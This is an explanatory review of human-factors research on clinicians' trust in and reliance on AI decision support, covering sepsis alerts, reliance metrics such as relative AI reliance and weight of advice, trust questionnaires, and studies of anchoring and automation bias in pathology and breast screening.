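# Clinicians' trust in AI decision support: calibration, differences between users, fit with the workplace, and accountability

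## What clinical AI decision support is and what human-factors research asks about it

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for decisions they make. The expert systems of the 1970s applied explicit rules, so a doctor who doubted the advice could trace the rule behind it. AI decision support draws its output from statistical patterns in data. Karraz and Shahin (2026) point out in *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating these tools, that such output is often hard to trace in this way.

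*Clinical Practice Improvement and Redesign*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists prevention, screening, diagnosis, treatment, drug dosing and test ordering among the decisions that clinical decision support software serves, and notes that people disagree about which features make a program decision support. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists the conditions for exemption, including that the software should enable clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation. This condition concerns the software's intended purpose, and whether clinicians on a busy ward actually review the basis is a separate, empirical question.

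### One patient and one decision

For example, a 71-year-old man with lung cancer might have a slowly rising temperature two days after an operation. A nurse enters his pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate in the electronic record, which also contains that morning's blood results. A model uses these data to compute a risk score, the probability that he is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the score passes a preset threshold, the software also alerts the nurse on screen.

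The nurse is the operator, the clinician who receives the AI output and acts on it. In other settings the operator might be a radiologist, a sonographer or a radiographer. The nurse has information that the model may lack, for example that the man looks grey and his wife finds him confused. She dismisses the alert or calls a doctor, the doctor orders antibiotics or waits, and the man gets better or does not. *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support* (Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, 2024) divides such a sequence into five stages: the clinician interacts with the tool, receives information, makes a decision, perhaps changes the care, and perhaps improves the outcome. Even a correct output may not change the care, and a change in care may not improve the outcome.

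The same man might encounter most other kinds of output during his illness. Software that analyses chest scans produces an image finding when it marks a suspicious spot. Before radiotherapy, a program outlines the tumour and the organs that the beam should spare, and a specialist corrects this contour. A treatment recommendation specifies an action, such as a drug and a dose. A language model, which generates text, may summarise his notes or answer a doctor's question.

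These outputs require different work from the operator. A risk score leaves the operator to decide what to do next, whereas a contour or a drafted note looks finished but still has to be checked for errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, treats checking drafts as a separate mode of work, with its own risk that the check becomes passive. Most of the studies (88) concerned diagnostic interpretation, while 26 concerned treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 paperwork, with some studies counted twice.

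In a briefing on these tools, AHRQ describes the clinician as a reviewer and the "final filter", and warns that this arrangement assumes people review machine output consistently well. The clinician is usually also accountable, which means having to explain and answer for a decision or its outcome, and liability is the legal form of this duty.

### From test accuracy to patient outcome

Developers usually report how accurately a model classifies stored cases with known outcomes. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, and it is lower where the condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A sepsis tool with high sensitivity and specificity in testing can therefore produce mostly false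 alerts on a ward where few patients have sepsis.

All three figures measure the tool's output, not what the nurse does with it. Karraz and Shahin argue that two tools with identical technical performance may therefore lead to entirely different clinical results. They attribute the gap between test results and patient benefit mainly to human and organisational causes. This is plausible, but it rests on a critical reading of 52 publications, not on a measurement of how much each cause contributes. Benefit can also be lost at later stages. Strong and colleagues observe that better detection need not improve outcomes if staffing, escalation routes or access to treatment stay the same.

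Human factors, also called ergonomics, studies what happens between a tool's output and the outcome. The first definition in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF/E* describes both a science and a profession. The science examines how people interact with the other elements of a system, and the profession applies the results to design, to improve both human well-being and the performance of the whole system. Human-factors researchers therefore study the nurse, the tool, the screen, the staffing and the other alarms together as one system.

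Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022), in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, criticise most current projects for optimising the AI in isolation and expecting staff and patients to adapt to it. Studying a tool as part of a system raises two further questions. The first is how the effect of AI output on decisions varies between operators, or in one operator over time (operator variability). The second is how well the tool suits the patients, tasks, staffing, equipment and workflow of the place that uses it (contextual fit).

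The eight principles come from a 2021 white paper by the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*. They ask developers and hospitals to

- support situation awareness, the clinician's grasp of what is going on;
- assess workload, which AI can raise as well as lower;
- guard against uncritical reliance;
- let users query the AI's behaviour;
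- design the AI to work within a team;
- train staff and give them chances to keep their skills;
- consider relationships between people, including whether AI draws staff away from patients;
- address ethical issues such as fairness and privacy.

Several of these concerns date from the automation research of the 1970s and 1980s. The list works best as a set of prompts because it sets no thresholds and its principles can conflict. For example, an explanation that takes a minute to read adds a minute of work.

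### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance are different things, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, namely how capable it is at the task. Trust is an operator's belief or attitude about how far they can depend on the AI. Reliance is whether the operator follows the AI's output.

The separation owes much to Lee and See (2004), whose *Trust in Automation* reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the psychological model they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. A nurse who trusts the sepsis score may leave it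 unread because three other patients need her, and a junior doctor who doubts it may follow it because the hospital's protocol requires that. So a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of behaviour, and frequent agreement with a tool is weak evidence of trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, similarly distinguishes between how clinicians feel about AI, whether they accept its recommendations, and how well they perform with it.

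Lee and See also distinguish trust based on performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A radiologist who trusts a tool only because of a run of correct results has little reason to keep trusting it after a conspicuous miss. Someone who also understands how the tool works and what it was built for has reason to lower their trust less sharply.

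### When reliance goes wrong

The usual names for the two opposite failures, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), a survey of research on how people work with automated systems. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Both have a long record outside medicine. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit.

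False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of them to designs that balance false alarms against missed events without considering how rare the event is. They also use the term automation abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, which can promote both misuse and disuse. The term is useful because "misuse" and "disuse" both sound like faults of the user. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 article on nursing, describes a nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and considers stable. After weeks of false positives, she dismisses it by reflex. If that third patient does have sepsis, her reflex is disuse, but the alert threshold is much of the cause.

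The clinical literature has more exact terms for single decisions. Over-reliance is following AI output that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. These terms apply to the sepsis tool as follows.

| Output and truth | Clinician goes along with it | Clinician goes against it |
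|---|---|---|
| Alert, sepsis present | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Alert, no sepsis | Over-reliance (error of commission) | Appropriate reliance |
| No alert, no sepsis | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| No alert, sepsis present | Over-reliance (error of omission) | Appropriate reliance |

An error of commission is acting on incorrect advice. An error of omission is failing to act because the tool raised no alert. In *Deciding with the machine*, for example, a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had flagged nothing. Both errors can arise from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking. Untreated sepsis may result from over-reliance if the clinician trusted the absence of an alert, or from under-reliance if the clinician ignored one.

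Karraz and Shahin propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for taking the absence of an alert as reassurance. They reserve "automation bias" for cases where the AI makes an active recommendation. The older usage of "automation bias" already covers omissions, so the new term adds less than it first appears to. Their more interesting hypothesis is that incident reports will miss this kind of harm, because the record will show that a clinician overlooked something but will contain no AI output.

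### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the AI's actual reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

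Good calibration overall does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose a tool is right nine times in ten and a radiologist trusts it to that degree. If she follows it every time, she also follows it in the one case in ten where it is wrong. To do better, she has to recognize when the tool is likely to be wrong, and Lee and See use two further ideas to describe what that takes.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust, as when a doctor trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity, unrelated to the test statistic of the same name, is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. A radiologist with high functional specificity might trust a chest X-ray tool's findings on collapsed lungs but doubt its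 findings on rib fractures. With high temporal specificity, her trust would also fall when the image came from a portable machine whose images the tool reads less well.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration assumes that someone can say whether the output was correct and that the options and goals are fixed. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, add that clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation, and that a wrong diagnosis from an AI may still prompt a useful test. The objection is weak for detecting a fracture, which is either present or absent. It is much stronger for choosing treatment in intensive care, where nobody can observe what another dose would have done and "right" often means "what a panel of experts would have chosen".

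### Four kinds of study

In a vignette study, clinicians decide on written or simulated cases instead of real patients. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), for example, tested decision support for injured patients in an online experiment with 35 medical providers from six health systems. It compared AI-synthesised information alone with information plus a recommendation. In such studies, researchers can give everyone the same cases and control what the AI gets wrong. The method cannot show how clinicians act when they are tired, interrupted and responsible for a real patient.

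A reader study is an experiment in which several clinicians interpret the same set of cases, usually with and without AI. They often read every case twice, with a gap between sessions so that their memory of the cases fades. This gives a clean comparison between clinicians working alone and with AI, and many studies also report how the AI performs alone. But the researchers choose the cases and sometimes the errors too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures from one mammography experiment to practice. The AI in that experiment was simulated, and 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong. A clinician who met that many errors in daily work might soon start ignoring the AI's suggestions.

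Simulation re-creates more of the working situation, and ranges from an image viewer on a desk to a full team rehearsing a massive blood transfusion. Lyell and colleagues also apply the term to an online study, which they call a low-fidelity simulation. In it, 34 medical students diagnosed nine patients from a short history and a chest X-ray. The researchers, posing as an AI, gave correct advice, incorrect advice or none. Accuracy rose with correct advice and fell with incorrect advice. Giving false advice in real care would be unethical, so simulation is well suited to showing that bad advice causes bad decisions. However, it does not measure patient outcomes, and researchers have to score decisions against guidelines or expert judgement. The students had also been told that the tool was sometimes wrong and that they should double-check it, a reminder that working clinicians may not get.

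A field study follows a tool in actual care, through a randomised trial, a comparison of periods before and after its introduction, computer logs, or observation and interviews. Only this design can measure effects on patients. It can also expose problems with how the tool fits into clinicians' work that no experiment outside actual care would reveal. Sivaraman and colleagues give the example of advice that appears after the clinician has entered the order. However, the results can be hard to attribute to the tool, because staffing and protocols may change along with the software. An alert can also look false when early antibiotics prevent the deterioration it predicted.

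Field evidence is also the scarcest. Only 11 of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed focused on implementation, and only 4 of the 26 on treatment decisions used patient-level clinical outcomes. Their search ended in October 2025, so even the newest systems in the review are more than a year old by late 2026. Findings about reliance on those systems may not hold for successors that make fewer or different errors.

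## How trust and reliance are measured

A clinician who agrees with an AI tool may have followed it or reached the same answer independently. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided alone. In most experiments, therefore, the clinician decides without the AI, sees its output, and decides again. A radiologist might call an X-ray normal, see that the software has marked a fracture, and change her answer or keep it.

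The sequence comes from psychological research on advice, in which a "judge" makes a decision, hears from an "advisor" and may then revise the decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so researchers have developed these measures mostly outside medicine.

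### Two measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) derives two measures from the sequence. Suppose a radiologist judges whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. She is right about 70 on her own, and the AI is right about 80. The table sorts the cases by who was right at first and shows what she did after seeing the AI's answer.

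| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | 55 cases (both agree) | 15 cases: she holds firm in 9 and gives way in 6 |
| Clinician wrong at first | 25 cases: she switches in 15 and stays wrong in 10 | 5 cases (both agree) |

Only the 40 cases of disagreement reveal reliance. In the other 60, she and the AI gave the same answer, so her final answer does not show whether the AI influenced her. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave those cases out and calculate two shares:

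- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with the clinician wrong and the AI right in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer. Here it is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with the clinician right and the AI wrong in which the clinician holds firm. Here it is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.60.

Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. If she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her, she ends up right in 55 + 15 + 9 = 79 cases, nine more than she got right alone and one fewer than the AI. Perfect reliance would have given 95, because neither she nor the AI was right in the remaining 5 cases.

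Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The radiologist narrowly fails that standard. The standard makes most sense where a hospital could let the AI decide alone. The gain from 70 to 79 matters more where a clinician must decide anyway.

Either measure can be misleading on its own. A radiologist who always adopted the AI's answer would have a relative AI reliance of 1, a relative self-reliance of 0, and a score of 80. One who always ignored it would have a relative AI reliance of 0, a relative self-reliance of 1, and a score of 70. Adding the two measures together shows whether the radiologist could tell good advice from bad. If she switched equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, the sum would be exactly 1. Her sum is 1.2, so she could tell the difference, but only to a modest degree.

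In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) applied the measures to 223 dermatologists in 2023. Each dermatologist rated 24 sets of skin images on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw AI advice that the researchers had made wrong for 5 of the sets, and rated the images again. In 1,384 decisions the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of these, a relative AI reliance of 0.10. In 569 decisions the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of these, a relative self-reliance of 0.86. The dermatologists' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, although the AI was right 79% of the time.

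The two measures add up to only 0.96 because the dermatologists gave way to wrong advice (14%) slightly more often than they adopted right advice (10%). Their high self-reliance therefore does not by itself show good judgement. The scoring may explain part of this result. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a correct rating became an error if it moved only as far as the middle, while a rating on the wrong side had to cross the middle entirely to count as corrected.

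### What counts as over-reliance when both were wrong

Studies differ in how they treat cases where the user's first answer already matched the AI's. Raees and Papangelis report that 10 of their 22 studies take the "traditional" view, which counts anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer as over-relying, even if they gave that answer before seeing the AI's. By this measure, the radiologist over-relied on 11 of the AI's 20 errors, or 55%. If we count only the cases where she started with a right answer, she switched to the AI's wrong one in 6 of 15, or 40%. Similarly, she ends up agreeing with the AI in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right, but she had already got 55 of them right before seeing its answer. Two papers could thus report quite different rates from identical behaviour, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives its denominator.

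Measures that leave out the cases of agreement also miss a possible harm, since an AI that confirms a wrong answer may stop a doctor from asking a colleague. In the study by Küper and colleagues, the dermatologist and the AI were both right or both wrong in 3,399 decisions, and the second answer differed in correctness from the first in only 9 of them. This shows how rarely people reconsider after the AI agrees with them, but researchers would need a comparison group that decides twice without AI to learn whether people would have reconsidered on their own.

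### Numerical estimates

Many outputs are numbers, such as a risk, a dose or a measurement, and a clinician can move part of the way towards them. Weight of advice measures how far the clinician moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves toward the AI's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between that estimate and her own first one. If she puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and she settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A value of 0 means she kept her estimate, 1 means she adopted the AI's, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The best value is often below 1. For example, if the doctor and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best value is 0.5, which puts her final estimate halfway between the two.

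The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. A doctor who starts at 58% and moves to 63% after seeing the AI's 60% has a weight of 2.5, though she barely changed her estimate. Küper and colleagues dealt with this by capping values at −1 and 1. Weight of advice also does not reflect whether the advice was right, so researchers have to calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. Among the dermatologists, it averaged about 0.1 for both, with a very small but statistically significant difference in favor of right advice.

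### Too little reliance or poor discrimination

The radiologist with 79 correct answers scored below the AI alone, which suggests that she should have relied on it more, but she also gave up 6 right answers to follow it, which suggests that she should have relied on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that such contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes how often a person follows the AI with whether they follow it in the right cases.

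The reliance level can be defined as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The radiologist followed it in 15 + 6 = 21 of 40 disagreements. Someone with perfect judgement would have followed it in 25, so by this definition she under-relied.

The two problems can be separated by comparing the first radiologist with a hypothetical second one, who also follows the AI in 21 disagreements, but picks them all from the 25 in which the AI was right. She would keep her own answer in the other 19 and be right in 15 of them, for a score of 55 + 21 + 15 = 91. The first radiologist scored 79, which is 16 points short of the ideal 95. Of these, 4 points (95 − 91) are reliance loss, from following the AI too seldom, and 12 (91 − 79) are discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

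Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that teamwork could add to the score of the better partner working alone, which here is 95 − 80 = 15 points. The reliance loss is then 0.27 and the discrimination loss is 0.80. They add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the AI alone.

The right remedy depends on this distinction. Guo and colleagues suggest that information about the AI's accuracy might help people who misjudge how reliable it is overall. People who cannot tell its good advice from its bad may need a clearer display, or more reason to study each case. This radiologist would gain one point by following the AI every time, but most of her possible gain depends on recognising its errors.

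However, only someone who already knew the answers could be sure of scoring 95. Guo and colleagues propose as a benchmark a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees only the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. If some of the AI's errors look exactly like its correct outputs, this benchmark falls below 95, and part of the 12 points was unattainable. In the extreme case where nothing distinguishes errors from correct outputs, the rational policy is to follow the AI every time, because it is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements. A relative self-reliance of 0 would then be appropriate.

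The framework can also weight errors by their consequences, so that a missed cancer counts more than an unnecessary biopsy. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance count every case equally. This flexibility requires researchers to specify the weights and estimate how much information each case contains.

### Trust questionnaires

Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people. In a typical questionnaire, from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people rate six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", on a seven-point scale. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 healthcare studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of these 57, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness (some used several methods). *From Trust in Automation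 to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of three decades of research, also found that questionnaires dominate. It describes eye-tracking in radiology as a fairly mature addition, since it can show how a reader searches an image.

Trust may not be a single quantity. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most common trust questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, which treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. They showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than one. This is plausible. A nurse who has never used a tool may have little trust or distrust in it, while one who has seen it both save and fail a patient may have a good deal of both, yet a single average would give them the same score.

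Some questionnaires also mix trust with reliance. In *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence* (2025), a survey of nurses, one of the eight trust items was "I would rely on AI without hesitation". This item measures intended behaviour, and agreeing with it would be unwise for any tool that makes mistakes. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, which shows that the nurses answered the items consistently but not that their answers predict what they do.

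Trust also depends on the patient, which a general trust score would not show. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 75% of 57 acute-care clinicians said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% said they would for critically ill patients in intensive care.

### How well ratings predict behaviour

On the available evidence, trust ratings predict reliance only weakly. Among the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice. People with more trust adopted correct advice more often, but also gave way to wrong advice more often. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two outcomes, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. Trust was therefore associated with following the AI in general, and there was no sign that it helped people follow the AI only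 when it was right.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, found a higher correlation of 0.43 between trust and following AI advice, equivalent to about 18% of the variation. But the reported correlation was negative within each of the three experimental groups. The overall figure may therefore reflect differences between the groups more than differences between people, and it is weak support for using questionnaires in place of measuring behaviour.

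In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded participants' ratings and behaviour for each case. The participants, 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians, each read 21 short fictional cases that GPT-4 had drafted. Every case came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right.

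Wrong recommendations scored 0.77 points lower than right ones on the seven-point scale, so participants noticed some difference. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). Choudhury and colleagues also counted 112 of 680 right recommendations (16%) as rejected, but in 26 of these a 45-second limit ran out before the participant chose. Without such time-outs, the share falls to 13%.

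A lower average rating for bad advice does not mean that people will refuse it. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants rejected the advice they rated low, so the study does not show that anyone recognised an error and accepted it anyway. Participants also did not give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot be calculated from the data, and some of those who accepted wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. The 50% is a poor guide to what happens on a ward because diagnosis is not usually a nurse's job, the recruitment company did not verify anyone's profession, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong more than half the time.

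The immediate feedback is also unlike ordinary work, where clinicians may learn whether a diagnosis was right only weeks later, or never. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had lay participants discuss reasoning questions with a language model that had consistently argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of being wrong did not reduce the model's influence. An experiment with instant feedback may therefore make clinicians' reliance look better calibrated than it would be in practice.

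### Objections to measuring reliance

Sivaraman and colleagues object to measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task, which they abbreviate to TRAP. These measures suit a clinician who accepts or rejects an output that answers exactly the question she is asking. But if an AI recommends a drug and a volume of fluid, an intensive care doctor might give the drug, halve the fluid and check the patient again in an hour. A form with only "accept" and "reject" can't record that response. Clinicians also use AI in ways its designers did not intend, for example by using an explanation of the output to justify a decision to a colleague. And because a tool can serve as an assistant, an expert colleague or an alarm, results for one role may not hold for another.

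Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon trust and reliance measures altogether, but they want experiments that look more like clinical work, with diagnoses in free text, simulated conversations with patients and teams, and measures of what the clinician is ultimately trying to achieve. But comparing decisions before and after the AI's output does not require a yes-or-no answer. Researchers can ask the intensive-care doctor for a full plan at both points and score the drug, the fluid and the follow-up separately. Unexpected benefits also do not cancel out errors. If a tool leads radiologists to abandon correct diagnoses, a hospital needs to know this even if they find its heat maps useful for teaching. The objection does hold for studies that record only acceptance or rejection, including the pilot in which most participants were nurses.

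Benk and Sokol base their objection to trust calibration on decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, where one can list the options and possible outcomes, and large-world problems, where even the goals may be unclear. Deciding whether a frail patient should have a major operation is close to a large-world problem, because she may work out what she wants only while discussing it. The AI's advice may change her goals, and therefore the standard for judging that advice.

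Benk and Sokol also point out that following advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. Others include using rules and routines, or taking small steps that can be reversed. A doctor who starts with a low dose and reviews it the next day has chosen a sensible strategy, but a reliance measure would record only that she departed from the recommended dose. Benk and Sokol therefore reject the benchmark of Guo and colleagues as a general solution, because it assumes that the options and their value are already settled.

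Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for small-world problems, and much of the clinical AI that researchers have tested addresses such problems. Their alternative, judging the quality of the decision process, is also hard to apply. They concede that most people would be reluctant to call a decision successful if it ended in injury, however sound the reasoning. Researchers who looked only at the process also could not discover that a well-structured process was leading to worse care. For large-world decisions, it seems better to score the parts that someone can check and report how far experts disagree about the rest.

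Raees and Papangelis would use behavioural measures instead of trust ratings, because ratings do not show whether people can tell right advice from wrong. They are right about judging reliance, but behavioural experiments put the output in front of clinicians and so miss those who would never open the tool at work. Ratings and interviews can help identify these clinicians and explain their reasons. Strong and colleagues recommend combining ratings, behaviour and calibration, and testing calibration under different error rates and time pressures.

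These methods do not yet give researchers a good way to measure reliance on generated text. Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures assume a fixed right answer, which generated text often doesn't have. For example, a language model's draft discharge summary might contain thirty statements, two of them false. If a doctor corrects one of the false statements, misses the other and deletes a true one, researchers have no agreed way to score her reliance.

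## How wrong AI advice leads clinicians into error

Suppose a radiologist opens a screening mammogram that shows a small cancer, but the AI has marked nothing. Because there are no marks, her first impression is that the breast is normal. She searches a little less than she would have alone, sees nothing that changes her mind, and reports the images as normal. If the AI had instead marked a harmless spot on a healthy woman's mammogram, similar steps could have led the radiologist to recall the woman for more tests.

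Researchers have measured how far clinicians' judgements move towards an AI's output and how often the final decisions are wrong. Eye-tracking gives some evidence about how clinicians search before deciding, but the claim that a shorter search causes the error is still mostly an inference.

### Anchoring on the AI's output

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgements towards information they saw earlier, even if it is wrong or irrelevant. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested for it with 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, because too little can give a false negative.

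Each participant made estimates from 20 images alone, then from the same 20 two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, so its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

A statistical model of the second round gave the following weights:

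second estimate = 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate + a constant

The AI's figure therefore counted for almost as much as the participant's own. If a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, the two weighted terms would add up to about 29%. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so a shift of this size could change whether the laboratory considers the sample usable.

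As with weight of advice, a value near one half is not in itself a sign of bad judgement. Estimates also moved towards the AI's figure when that figure was poor, though less strongly, which is more worrying. But nobody in the experiment judged the images twice without AI. A second unaided estimate might also have been nearer the AI's figure, because the pathologist and the AI were estimating the same true percentage. Some of the shift behind the 0.44 may therefore have happened without the AI's advice.

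Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants' estimates crossed the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), a participant switched from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29, a participant switched from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the AI. Although these switches introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, the average error of the estimates fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

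The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with a correct answer must therefore have abandoned it more than 7% of the time. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other specialties reported comparable rates of 6% to 11%.

These reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth against 19.4 without it, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. Across all the estimates, reliance on the AI rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). Earlier experiments outside medicine gave conflicting results on whether hurried people rely more or less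 on automation. A ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure of a long list of waiting cases.

### Searching less and missing what the AI missed

Aviation researchers suspected decades ago that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence, according to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine. Eye-tracking in radiology is a way to test this.

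In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 healthy cases that it marked.

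On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is the clearest evidence that experienced readers can miss a cancer they would otherwise have found because the AI did not mark it. With AI, they also fixated slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

The eye-tracking data do not establish why readers missed cancers, although AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* treats them as an explanation. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. The rate also covers the whole case, so it does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. Some may have looked at it and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it, in which case a longer search would not have helped.

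A second eye-tracking result is that individual fixations were 0.02 seconds shorter with AI (0.54 against 0.56 seconds), but it is unclear which cases this applies to. The conference abstract by Taib and colleagues gives these figures for healthy cases with false marks, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the later journal article, gives them for the missed cancers.

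On healthy cases that the tool had falsely marked, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers recalled fewer healthy women despite the marks. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram with three marks, which the tool scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers called something on it suspicious without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

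The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. The comparison cannot exclude this because everyone read without AI first, but greater reluctance seems unlikely to account for the whole fall in sensitivity.

AI can narrow a radiologist's search without making detection worse. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers' abstract, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), reports that detection improved with AI. *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the results, reports that the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it, but that they spent 5.4 seconds on the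 lesions with AI, compared with 4.4 seconds without it.

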